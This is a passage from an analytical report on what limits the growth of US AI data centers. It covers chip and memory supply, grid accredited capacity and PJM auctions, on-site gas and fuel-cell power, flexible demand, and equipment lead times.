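AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, but they would be much slower because the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. An HBM stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory occupying the same length of the chip's edge delivers at most about 0.13. Customers might accept slower chips for cheap work that isn't urgent, but Patel thinks most will pay for speed.

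Packaging is easier to expand. It was the main bottleneck a few years earlier, but Chiam and colleagues considered it tight and easing by March 2026, and TSMC had little reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply could fill. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* reports that TSMC's managers said in July that packaging was still short. But outside companies such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and some Google and Amazon chips use Intel's packaging. It is harder for other manufacturers to replace TSMC's 3-nanometer production.

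Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit on chip production in 2028 or 2029. A year with 70 GW of Rubin-like systems would need 3.85 million 3-nanometer wafers, about twice the middle estimate for 2026, but TSMC will have new fabs by 2028 and some AI chips will move to its 2-nanometer process. New memory fabs should also be opening, and chipmakers will need more tools to fill the added space. A 70 GW year would use about 58% of the roughly 425 EUV tools in place at the start of 2028, and an 80 GW year would use 66%.

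## How much new demand can the US grid serve each year?

In 2025, US companies added 53 GW of power plants and batteries, the most in any year since 2002, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar farms provided 27.2 GW of that and batteries 15 GW. Developers planned to add another 86 GW in 2026.

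Capacity additions in 2026 will probably fall short of the total planned for the year, even though many projects open in December. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) found that solar led additions in the first half of the year by a wide margin, followed by batteries. Solar added 11.5 GW and batteries 8.2 GW, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026*. That is about a quarter of the solar and a third of the battery capacity planned for the year.

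Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026) reports the latest EIA figures, which cover the 12 months to the end of September 2026. Solar capacity grew by 27.6 GW, batteries by 18.2 GW, wind by 10.0 GW and gas by 5.8 GW. Coal shrank by 2.7 GW and nuclear did not change, so the net gain was about 59 GW.

### Why 53 GW of plants can't carry 53 GW of data centers

These are all figures for nameplate capacity, the rated maximum output. Most of the new equipment runs far below its maximum on average, and batteries only store what other plants generate. Suppose that solar farms average a quarter of their maximum output, which is typical, and that all the other plants opened in 2025 ran flat out all year. Their average output would be:

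27.2 GW × 0.25 + 10.8 GW ≈ 18 GW

Data centers with 53 GW of facility power would draw about 37 GW at 70% average use, twice as much. The true gap is wider because much of the 10.8 GW is wind.

The timing of electricity supply is a bigger problem than the annual total. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and data centers run at night and through windless cold spells. Planners therefore ask how much a new power plant would help in the hours when the grid is closest to running short.

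### What another gigawatt is worth

Planners simulate a grid through many years of weather and equipment failures. The usual American standard allows a shortage on one day in ten years. To find a plant's effective load carrying capability (ELCC), planners add the plant to the simulation, which lowers the risk of a shortage, and then add constant demand until the risk returns to its original level. If a 100 MW plant lets the grid serve 40 MW more demand, its ELCC is 40% and it has 40 MW of accredited capacity.

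How much new demand a solar farm can serve depends on what the grid already has. For example, a grid might have 100 GW of reliable plants and demand that reaches 100 GW at 4 p.m. and 95 GW at 8 p.m., after dark. If solar farms there produce half of their maximum at 4 p.m., the first 10 GW of solar supplies 5 GW in the afternoon, and the grid can carry 5 GW more demand around the clock. That raises demand at 8 p.m. to 100 GW, which is all the reliable plants can supply. Another 10 GW of solar would add 5 GW in the afternoon but nothing at 8 p.m., so the grid could not carry any more round-the-clock demand. The first 10 GW therefore has an effective load-carrying capability (ELCC) of 50%, and the next 10 GW has an ELCC of zero.

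Batteries also lose value as more are added, though more slowly. Suppose that demand is 100 GW for four hours and 96 GW for the next four, and low enough at other times for batteries to recharge. The first 4 GW of four-hour batteries can run at full power through the highest demand, so other plants need to supply at most 96 GW, and the batteries' ELCC is 100%. But those plants must now supply 96 GW for eight hours. Another 4 GW of batteries holds 16 gigawatt-hours, which can supply only 2 GW over eight hours, an ELCC of 50%.

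Real ratings show the same effect. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states, mostly in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* credits four-hour batteries with 57% of their nameplate capacity. *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings* shows that falling to 42% for 2030/31 and 30% for 2032/33, though ratings beyond 2029/30 are only indicative. Solar panels that track the sun get 7%, largely because PJM's risk of shortage has shifted toward winter, when demand peaks around dawn.

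Gas plants don't get full credit either, because they can break down or run out of fuel in severe cold. PJM gives 75% to combined-cycle plants, which use their exhaust heat to generate more power. It gives 59% to simple combustion turbines that burn only gas and 76% to those that can also burn oil.

### From nameplate to accredited additions

The table applies PJM's ratings to the latest 12 months of national changes. It treats every battery as a four-hour battery, all solar as tracking solar and all gas as combined-cycle.

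| Type | Net change (GW) | 2029/30 rating | Accredited (GW) | 2032/33 rating | Accredited (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | +27.6 | 7% | 1.9 | 7% | 1.9 |
| Batteries | +18.2 | 57% | 10.4 | 30% | 5.5 |
| Wind | +10.0 | 37% | 3.7 | 38% | 3.8 |
| Gas | +5.8 | 75% | 4.3 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Coal | −2.7 | 84% | −2.3 | 83% | −2.2 |
| Total | +59 | – | 18 | – | 13 |

The 59 GW of nameplate capacity is worth about 13 to 18 GW, and nearly all of the difference between those two totals comes from batteries. Developers plan to add another 24.3 GW of batteries over the next 12 months. At the 42% that PJM expects for 2030/31, those would be worth 10.2 GW. That is slightly less than the past year's battery additions are worth at 57%, even though those additions were smaller.

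PJM's ratings are only a rough fit for the whole country. About 64% of US battery capacity is in Texas and California, which are outside PJM. The EIA's table lists batteries by power, not by how many hours they last. Some Texas batteries run for only one or two hours, which would make their estimated contribution too high. Solar can merit a rating above 7% where demand peaks on summer afternoons, but in parts of Texas with congested power lines, planners give additional solar no credit, according to Ontiveros and colleagues.

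Their own model, from June 2026, uses ratings for each region. They track 40,000 generating units, use satellite images and past construction times to predict when new ones will open, and convert the result to accredited capacity. They forecast a net gain of about 15 GW a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. The table's two totals, which come from a much cruder method, fall on either side of 15 GW and give that figure some support.

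They also expect less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because too few plants are far enough along to open by then. The EIA's figures so far are consistent with this. Gas capacity grew by 5.8 GW in the year to September, and developers' plans for the following 12 months imply a gain of only 1.7 GW after retirements.

Even 15 GW a year would be a sharp change from recent years. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the think tank CSIS, applied PJM's ratings to the whole US fleet. It found that nameplate capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but accredited capacity had stayed flat or fallen because wind and solar had replaced coal. This did little harm while demand was hardly growing.

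### A grid that is already short

Accredited capacity limits new demand through headroom:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that US headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. Headroom in PJM is already negative, at least on paper.

PJM holds an auction in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, and large customers can commit to cutting their use. Some utilities cover their own customers outside the auction. For the year starting in June 2027, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) gives these accredited amounts:

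- 134.5 GW from the auction
- 11.3 GW from utilities outside it
- 152.3 GW required for peak demand and reserves

The supply adds up to 145.8 GW, so headroom is −6.5 GW. In nameplate terms, PJM wants 20% more capacity than peak demand and got 14.4% more. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gave 14.8% and a gap of 6.6 GW, and some news coverage still uses those figures. The gap changed because PJM later subtracted 0.1 GW from demand to account for customers who use less when prices rise.

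In PJM's accounting, an accredited gigawatt supports slightly more than a gigawatt of peak demand. PJM's plants are accredited at an average of about 77% of their nameplate capacity, so a 20% reserve margin in nameplate terms requires accredited capacity equal to 93% of peak demand (1.20 × 0.77). The requirement can be below 100% because each rating measures what one more plant of that type would add, and the whole fleet contributes more than the sum of those ratings. For a national estimate, it is close enough to assume that each accredited gigawatt supports one gigawatt of peak demand.

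The next auction, in July 2026, also fell short. PJM (2026) announced a shortfall of 6.8 GW for 2028/2029. Forecast peak demand had risen by about 1.4 GW since the previous auction, largely because of data centers and other large users. New plants and upgrades to old ones offered just 0.5 GW of accredited capacity, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). PJM bought 3.7 GW more supply than in the previous auction, but mainly because it had raised its capacity ratings and more existing plants took part.

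The auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/2025 to $333 for 2027/2028, when it reached a cap, so it must have been high enough to attract attention. Only 0.8 GW of offers were above the cap, so raising it would have helped only a little at such short notice. PJM held both auctions about two years ahead instead of the usual three, and a new gas plant takes longer than that to build.

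PJM had also used up its spare capacity before AI demand arrived. Owners closed about 54 GW of mostly older plants between 2011 and 2023, and efficient new gas plants made up for them while demand was flat. PJM now expects its summer peak to rise by 82 GW in 15 years, to 239 GW. In August it asked federal regulators to approve a special auction for new supply (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

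### The rest of the country

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found in its latest assessment that supply had improved for the winter of 2026–27. Parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could still face shortages in extreme weather because of limits on pipelines and power lines, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026). NERC's summer assessment had found no high-risk regions, though analysts quoted in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) called it a reprieve rather than a fix.

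NERC's long-term outlook is much worse than its seasonal ones. Its 2025 long-term assessment found that 13 of 23 areas in North America could run short of electricity over the next decade. The outlooks are compatible because the seasonal assessments cover only demand that has arrived. If data centers open late, the next winter looks safer, but a shortage may still come later.

The outlook also varies a lot by region. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* includes a report that it is improving at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, because forecast new supply has overtaken demand growth. That doesn't help Virginia much, because transmission lines limit how much power one region can import from another.

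### What slows new plants

A new plant first needs an interconnection study, in which engineers simulate the grid with the plant connected, look for lines and equipment it would overload, and decide which upgrades its developer must pay for. According to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), approval usually takes four to six years. In PJM, a project due by June 2027 probably applied between 2015 and 2021, before the current surge in demand.

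PJM used to study projects one after another, so weak projects could delay better ones behind them. It now studies them in groups, gives priority to those that are ready, and expects the process to take one to two years. In June 2026, federal regulators approved a faster track for some plants that takes about ten months.

Many approved projects never get built, so faster studies won't be enough. About 57 GW of projects in PJM have finished their studies and signed or been offered a connection agreement. But since 2020, developers have terminated agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas.

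Approved gigawatts are also nameplate capacity. One group of 278 projects still in PJM's study process totals 29.8 GW, with solar the largest part. At PJM's 2029/30 ratings, these projects would provide 10 to 13 GW of accredited capacity, depending on how PJM rates those that combine two technologies. If developers built them all and demand stopped growing, that would more than cover the 6.8 GW shortfall.

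Permits are the most common cause of delay that PJM records, accounting for 29% of the changes to construction milestones since 2023. Supply-chain problems account for 23%. PJM also cites a finding by Columbia University's Sabin Center that local opposition and zoning rules contribute to the cancellation of at least 30% of large wind and solar projects during siting.

For gas, the main obstacle is equipment. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines. The wait for a turbine, or for the transformer that raises a plant's output to grid voltage, has grown from about 18 months to three to four years. PJM's estimate for a whole gas project has risen from 24 months to 44, and Ontiveros and colleagues estimate four to six years for combined-cycle plants in some regions. A utility that orders a turbine today is therefore unlikely to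 have the plant running before 2030. Ontiveros and colleagues also report a surge in turbines for resale, which may let some buyers move faster.

Developers hesitate to order so far ahead. A new gas plant can cost $2.5 billion and take about five years to complete, while a PJM auction guarantees the owner a price for only one year. If data-center demand is lower than expected, the plant could earn too little to repay its debt.

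Transmission can delay a data center even where there is enough generation. New transmission projects have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, according to Anthropic. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a data center 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers any sooner. Utilities also have little recent practice at expanding the grid, which Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, blames on roughly 25 years of slow demand growth (Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

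Changes in tax policy threaten solar and wind more than they threaten accredited capacity. A new solar or wind project can now get federal tax credits only if construction began by July 2026 or if it opens by the end of 2027 (Taylor and Reolfi 2026, *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*). Solar additions may fall after that. If they fell by half, accredited additions would fall by only about 1 GW a year at PJM's rating, though the loss of energy would be much larger.

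### What is left for data centers

The 15 GW already allows for retirements. When a coal plant closes, new plants have to replace its capacity before they can serve new demand. By PJM's ratings, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 12 GW of solar. As recently as 2023, analysts expected 70–100 GW of the country's coal capacity to close by 2035, according to CSIS. Replacing that capacity would have taken roughly 5 to 7 GW of accredited additions a year, but owners are now delaying closures, partly because the plants have become more profitable and partly because of federal orders.

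It is unclear exactly how fast coal capacity is shrinking. Taylor and Reolfi found that less than 1 GW retired in 2025, the lowest since 2009, while Electrek (2026) reports a net fall of 4.4 GW that year, based on EIA data. Part of the difference may be that a net change can include plants whose owners converted them to gas or lowered their rated capacity.

Growth in other demand does have to come out of the 15 GW. Factories, electric cars and heat pumps all need power. In 2023, before most of the AI boom, the EIA projected that US electricity demand would rise by 14–28% between 2025 and 2050, or 0.5–1.0% a year. This is a reasonable guide to growth without the boom. The US peak is about 760 GW, so growth at that rate would add 4 to 8 GW a year, which leaves:

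15 GW − (4 to 8 GW) = 7 to 11 GW a year

This is facility power, which at a PUE of 1.3 would support 5 to 8 GW of new IT capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues expect accredited additions of over 20 GW by 2030, when the grid could serve at least 12 to 16 GW of new facility power a year.

The result is close to BloombergNEF's estimate that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-center demand in a year. The result is also about half of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects US data centers to add in 2026. Spare capacity from earlier years and on-site generators can cover some of the difference, and a new data center rarely draws its full power in its first year.

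### The gas boom of the early 2000s

The United States has added capacity much faster before. According to CSIS, companies opened over 220 GW from 2001 to 2005, most of it gas-fired, or about 44 GW a year. At today's 75% rating, that would count as about 33 GW of accredited capacity a year, more than twice the current pace. If the industry matched that rate and other demand grew as above, the grid could serve 25 to 29 GW of new data centers a year.

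A repeat of the earlier gas-plant boom before 2030 is unlikely, because developers would have needed to order most of the turbines already. CSIS found nearly 30 GW of new gas capacity due by 2030 in EIA data, and a broader S&P survey found more than 70 GW. Even the larger figure would average only about 14 GW a year over five years. In the earlier boom, too many plants opened at once, and several of their owners, including Mirant and Calpine, went bankrupt. Manufacturers and lenders who remember this have a reason to expand slowly.

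The early 2000s are better evidence about the 2030s. American crews, pipelines and grid operators could handle 44 GW of new plants a year then, so the present limit is mostly due to plants being ordered late and factories expanding little. Anthropic reports that China added more than 400 GW in 2024, although much of that was solar and wind, which would have a far lower accredited value.

### How firm is the limit?

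Accredited capacity measures how much power plants can be relied on to supply in the tightest few hours of the year, and the grid has unused capacity in most other hours. US demand averages roughly 500 GW, about a third below its peak. Coal plants averaged 42% of their maximum output in 2023, down from 61% in 2014. Data centers could use this idle capacity if they cut their demand in the tightest hours. Ontiveros and colleagues think this could free tens of gigawatts. Data centers that never cut their demand don't get this benefit, and PJM reports that over 90% of data-center load is continuous.

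A planner who assumes that every new data center draws its maximum power at the grid's peak will also reserve too much capacity. If data centers draw 80% of their facility power at that time, 7 to 11 GW of available grid capacity would support 9 to 14 GW of new sites.

The ratings change from year to year. PJM lowered its rating for gas-only combustion turbines from 67% for 2028/29 to 59% for 2029/30. The choice of battery rating can change the accredited value of a year's national additions by 5 GW, as the table shows, so the 15 GW estimate has a wide margin of error.

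Regulators can also accept thinner reserves. According to PJM's report on the July auction, a shortfall means smaller reserves and more risk, not necessarily blackouts. PJM's target has also risen a lot. The 14.7% margin it expects across the whole region for 2028/2029 equals its target for 2021/2022. PJM had good reasons to raise the target, because severe winter storms had shown that many gas plants can fail together. But the size of the shortfall depends partly on how much risk PJM will accept. Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reported that lower demand forecasts, delayed retirements and plants available only in winter could nearly close the 2027/2028 shortfall.

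But a grid can run down its reserves only once. Lowering the reserve margin by five percentage points nationwide would free about 38 GW of nameplate capacity, or roughly 30 GW of accredited capacity at PJM's average rating. Data centers growing at the rate SemiAnalysis forecasts would use that up in less than two years. After that, the grid could add only as much demand as its new plants could support, and the risk of blackouts would be higher.

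## How far can on-site power and flexible demand raise that limit?

New power plants will let the US grid serve perhaps 7 to 11 GW of new data centers a year. Developers can add to that by generating electricity at the data center, or by agreeing to use less in the few hours when the grid is short of power. Both usually cost more or give less reliable power than an ordinary grid connection, so how much they add depends partly on what AI companies will pay.

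### Can AI companies buy their way out?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that they can, and that power shortages will probably delay data centers by months rather than years. The argument has four premises:

1. US electricity supply stagnated for decades because demand did. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly flat, which suggests that there was no great unmet demand.
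2. AI data centers in the United States might need 100 GW by 2030, about 10% of the country's peak capacity. That means growth of 2–3% a year, a rate last seen around the 1980s.
3. In a leading data center, chips cost about ten times as much as power. A company that will pay for the chips will also pay a high price for electricity.
4. At higher prices, gas, solar and idle grid capacity can together supply enough.

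Utilities built so little because demand was flat, but we can't infer from that how quickly they can start again. Prices are also no longer flat in some places, as PJM's recent capacity auctions show.

The claim about cost is easy to check. A data center with a gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion to build and equip, or $6 billion a year over five years. That overstates the yearly cost somewhat, because buildings outlast chips. At 70% average use, the site needs 6.13 TWh a year. Ostrovsky puts the average US electricity price since 2000 at roughly 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in today's money. Large industrial customers usually pay less, so the table also includes a price of 7.5 cents, half the lower figure.

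| Electricity price (cents per kWh) | Electricity ($ billion a year) | Capital ($ billion a year) | Electricity's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.46 | 6 | 7% |
| 15 | 0.92 | 6 | 13% |
| 30 | 1.84 | 6 | 23% |

Doubling the electricity price from 15 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour raises the total cost by only 13%. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that a company renting out AI computers earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. A six-month delay therefore costs it $5–6 billion in revenue per gigawatt, about as much as the doubled electricity price would add over five years.

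The last premise is the weakest, because money can't always buy more equipment in time. By Epoch AI's count, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy plan to produce more than 200 GW of gas turbines through 2030. But that total covers worldwide sales, and the United States provides only 20–40% of the two companies' revenue. The same share of the turbines would be 40 to 80 GW, or 32 to 64 GW at the 80% rating that Epoch AI uses for gas, and other customers want turbines too. Epoch AI also counts 200 GW of new solar as 40 GW of supply for data centers, but at PJM's latest rating of 7%, it would be 14 GW.

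Much of this equipment will go to utilities and ordinary solar developers, so it is already included in the forecast of about 15 GW of new accredited grid capacity a year. To raise the limit, data centers need generators that the grid wasn't going to get, or a way to use the grid without adding to its peak demand.

Whether there is enough power also depends on how much AI companies want. Epoch AI's figure of 100 GW is far below SemiAnalysis's forecast, so there could be enough power to meet the first but not the second.

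### How much on-site power is coming?

Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast in June 2026 that on-site power would supply over 40 GW of US data centers by 2028, and well over half of the new ones from then on. They expect the market for the equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029, but this is an estimate of potential sales, and factories might not be able to deliver that much.

Very little of this is running yet. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) projects that on-site plants will power about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would take about 13 times as much. The paper also counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI data centers, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026.

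A gigawatt of generators supports much less than a gigawatt of computers. At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, 2.3 GW of gas engines will power 1.4 GW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.64. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling on the hottest days and the rest to spare engines. At the same ratio, 75 GW of orders would support about 46 GW of IT capacity. That is enough for 40 GW, provided that nearly all the orders are for American sites and the projects go ahead. If SemiAnalysis's 40 GW counts generators instead of computers, it would support only about 24 GW of IT capacity.

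Some on-site power adds nothing to the national supply because it comes from plants that already serve the grid. Connecting directly to these plants gets data centers power sooner but leaves less for other grid customers. Several developers plan to do this in Texas, including 1.2 GW for Amazon at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2.9 GW of such projects.

### Engines, fuel cells, small turbines and solar

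The large turbines that utilities prefer take years to arrive, so data-center developers have turned to small gas turbines, gas engines and fuel cells. The small turbines are either jet engines adapted for use on the ground or simpler industrial designs. Gas engines work like car engines and can be as small as half a megawatt. Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

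| Source | Cost per kW | Delivery and installation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months in late 2025, then often 2–4 weeks to install | Boom Supersonic plans 1 GW in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029 |
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months, then from weeks up to 10 months to install | INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030 |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | Bloom Energy plans 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 |
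| Off-grid solar with batteries | – | About 2 years, including land and permits | About 28 GW of solar and 18 GW of batteries opened in the past year, mostly for the grid |

The costs and most of the delivery times come from Pandey and colleagues, and the solar estimate comes from a proposal that Epoch AI cites. Turbines have since become harder to get. Holbrook and colleagues report that by September 2026, manufacturers had no open slots until after 2030. One buyer took over another's place in the queue for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. A data center can easily afford that, which is consistent with Epoch AI's argument, but the sale didn't increase the supply of turbines.

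Engine production is easier to expand than turbine production. Turbine blades need exotic alloys to survive extreme heat, and only four Western companies make most of the blades. Engines run cooler and consist mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. Utilities also buy few engines, which leaves more for data centers. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers grew from 12 to 22 in about a year.

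Even so, a market of 50 GW a year looks very ambitious. INNIO, Bloom and Boom together plan about 14 GW a year, and INNIO has other customers. The rest would have to come from Caterpillar, many smaller manufacturers and the makers of large turbines.

Solar needs no fuel or air permits, but supplying a constant gigawatt off-grid takes at least 4 GW of panels if they average a quarter of their maximum output, plus enough batteries to last the night. The panels would cover about 120 square kilometers, twice the area of Manhattan. Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. They reported 99.2% availability over seven months. When Epoch AI published its essay, it knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar.

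### Gas, permits and reliability

A gigawatt of gas engines burns roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, so a large campus usually needs its own pipeline. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana that will take 19 months from the federal application to first gas. It will supply utility plants that serve a Meta campus, but an on-site plant would face a similar wait. Pipelines that stay within Texas need no federal certificate, and some developers there build their own. The New Mexico campus still lacks its pipeline. SemiAnalysis now expects first gas there in spring 2027, much earlier than its June forecast implied.

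Gas contracts can also show which plans are serious. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas applied for an air permit covering 5.2 GW of generators but had contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW.

Air permits limit the size of a plant. With good pollution controls, a gas plant might emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a plant of about 259 MW running at full power all year would emit 250 tons, the threshold for a stricter review. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already polluted, the threshold is 25 tons, which a plant of about 26 MW would reach.

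Developers respond by choosing carefully which state to build in. The power plant for xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis is across the border in Mississippi, where the state let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. That decision faces a challenge in federal court. Air permits are meant to limit pollution, and Ostrovsky cites a University of Tennessee analysis that found nitrogen dioxide spiked near xAI's first Memphis site after the company installed gas turbines.

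Fuel cells emit much less. Texas approved a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than a month, for a $900 fee. But New Mexico's supreme court has paused the permit process for Oracle's fuel cells, so cleaner equipment doesn't guarantee quick approval.

An off-grid plant also has to be reliable without the grid's backup. The US grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. To come close to that, a 200 MW site might install 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 286 MW in total, so that it still has enough power when some fail or are under maintenance. The plant must also handle rapid swings in the computers' power demand. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a generator's shaft, and xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth it.

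### Accepting more downtime

Data-center operators traditionally aimed for 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, and bought backup generators and batteries to reach it. Meta now aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centers, which have no backup generators, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. AI companies can tolerate the extra downtime partly because chips fail so often during large training runs that operators already know how to stop and restart a run.

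Suppose that a site accepts 99% instead of the grid's 99.93%. It loses about 81 more hours a year. At $11 billion of rental revenue per gigawatt, that is:

81 ÷ 8,760 × $11 billion ≈ $0.1 billion a year

Backup generators cost about $1 billion per gigawatt, so they would take about ten years to pay for themselves. The choice is less clear for a company selling access to its own models. Holbrook and colleagues estimate revenue from such sales at up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At the top of that range, the generators would pay for themselves in little more than a year.

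Opening early is worth more than avoiding the additional downtime in either case. Opening a month early adds 730 hours of operation, as many as the site would lose to the additional downtime in nine years. A whole on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, compared with $38 billion for the data center and its chips. At rental prices, the plant pays for itself, excluding fuel, if it lets the data center open about six months earlier.

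### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

The grid has plenty of idle capacity outside its peak hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimates how much new demand the existing system could serve if the new users cut back during those hours.

They took nine years of hourly demand, from 2016 to 2024, for 22 grid areas that cover 95% of US peak demand. For each area, they assumed that the grid could always serve the highest summer and winter demand on record. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off. If an area's record is 100 GW and existing users need 94 GW, for example, a new 10 GW load has to give up 4 GW for that hour. They added these cuts over the year and divided by what the new load would use if it never stopped:

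curtailment rate = energy cut ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

Finally, they searched for the largest new load that kept the average rate within a chosen limit.

| Curtailment rate | New load (GW) | Hours with any cut, per year | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

A curtailment rate of 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but the cuts are mostly partial and spread over 85 hours. The new load keeps at least half of its power in 88% of those hours. At rental prices, the lost computing would be worth less than $30 million a year per gigawatt.

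The 76 GW is a one-time gain, and it overstates what developers could connect. Norris and colleagues left out transmission limits, and a local line can overload even when the region has plenty of power. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the main problem is delivering electricity to data centers, more than generating it. Cuts would also last longer than average in bad years. And the study looked only at the hours of highest demand, which aren't always the riskiest on a grid with a lot of solar.

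Their estimate is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out the reserves that planners keep above record demand, which could serve some additional load. This matters less in PJM, which no longer has as much reserve as it wants.

### What companies and regulators have tried

Bitcoin miners have adjusted their power use to help the grid for years. Texas had registered more than 750 MW of computing load that the grid operator can turn down, and one mining company sometimes cut its use by 95% at peak times. AI data centers have started doing this more recently. Google has agreed to reduce its use when necessary in Indiana and Tennessee. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged to cut power in grid emergencies at US campuses it develops directly (Geman 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). The pledge does not cover campuses that other companies develop for OpenAI.

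Texas has gone furthest in writing rules. Under a framework that took effect in July 2026, a data center can connect at its full size before the power lines it needs are ready if the grid operator can cut its power use when lines are congested. Another option lets a site with its own generators connect if it limits how much it draws from the grid, for example to 100 MW for a 1,000 MW site. State regulators also approved a data center next to a wind farm, with a requirement that the data center cut its power use rapidly in emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). Federal regulators have approved non-guaranteed transmission service for large users in the central United States (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*).

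Progress elsewhere is slower. PJM proposed that data centers could avoid some charges by agreeing to be cut off first in an emergency, with compulsory cuts if too few volunteered. Technology companies objected that existing customers faced no such obligation, and utilities questioned PJM's authority. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, June 2026) found that data centers and utilities were still looking for common operating rules. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* attributes the slow progress to a lack of incentives. Markets can pay power plants to produce less when there is too much electricity, but have no similar framework for paying large users to consume less when there is too little.

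Flexible demand also conflicts with the move to cheaper, less reliable sites that lack backup generators. A data center with generators can disconnect from the grid for two hours and keep computing, but one without them has to slow down its computers or move the work elsewhere.

### A rough total

We can combine the three sources for 2027 to 2029, in gigawatts of US IT capacity a year:

- New grid supply: 5 to 8 GW, from the estimate of 7 to 11 GW of facility power.
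- On-site power: 15 GW if the 75 GW of equipment on order enters service evenly over three years, all of it at American sites. If a third of it fails or arrives later, 10 GW.
- Flexible demand: about 4 GW, if data centers use a quarter of Duke's 76 GW over four years. This is a guess, since no one has tried it on that scale.

The total is 19 to 27 GW a year, about three to four times what the grid alone could support. That would be enough to reach Epoch AI's 100 GW by the end of 2030. AI data centers in the United States now have roughly 32 GW of facility power, so they would need to add about 17 GW a year, or 13 GW of IT capacity.

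SemiAnalysis's forecast implies additions of about 30 GW in 2027 and 42 GW in 2028. To reach those figures, developers need more on-site equipment than they had ordered by September 2026. If they kept ordering 20 GW a quarter, a year's orders would support another 49 GW of IT capacity, but most of the engines and fuel cells would arrive in 2028 or later.

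## Can equipment makers and builders keep up?

A developer with land, permits and a source of power still needs thousands of workers, many of them electricians, to build the data center. The project also needs heavy electrical equipment, which can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct.

### The wait for equipment

Power reaches a large campus at high voltage. Transformers in its substation lower the voltage, and smaller "padmount" transformers beside the buildings lower it again. Switchgear distributes the power and contains the breakers that cut it off when something fails. Batteries keep the computers running until the backup generators start, and chillers remove the heat.

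| Equipment | Typical or reported wait |
|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average in 2025, up to 4 or 5 years for some units |
| Transformers that raise a power plant's output to grid voltage | 144 weeks on average in 2025 |
| Bushings for tap changers, a small part inside large transformers | 3–5 years |
| Transformers and switchgear for data-center buildings | 12–18 months |
| Factory-built power and cooling systems from Vertiv | Over 12 months |

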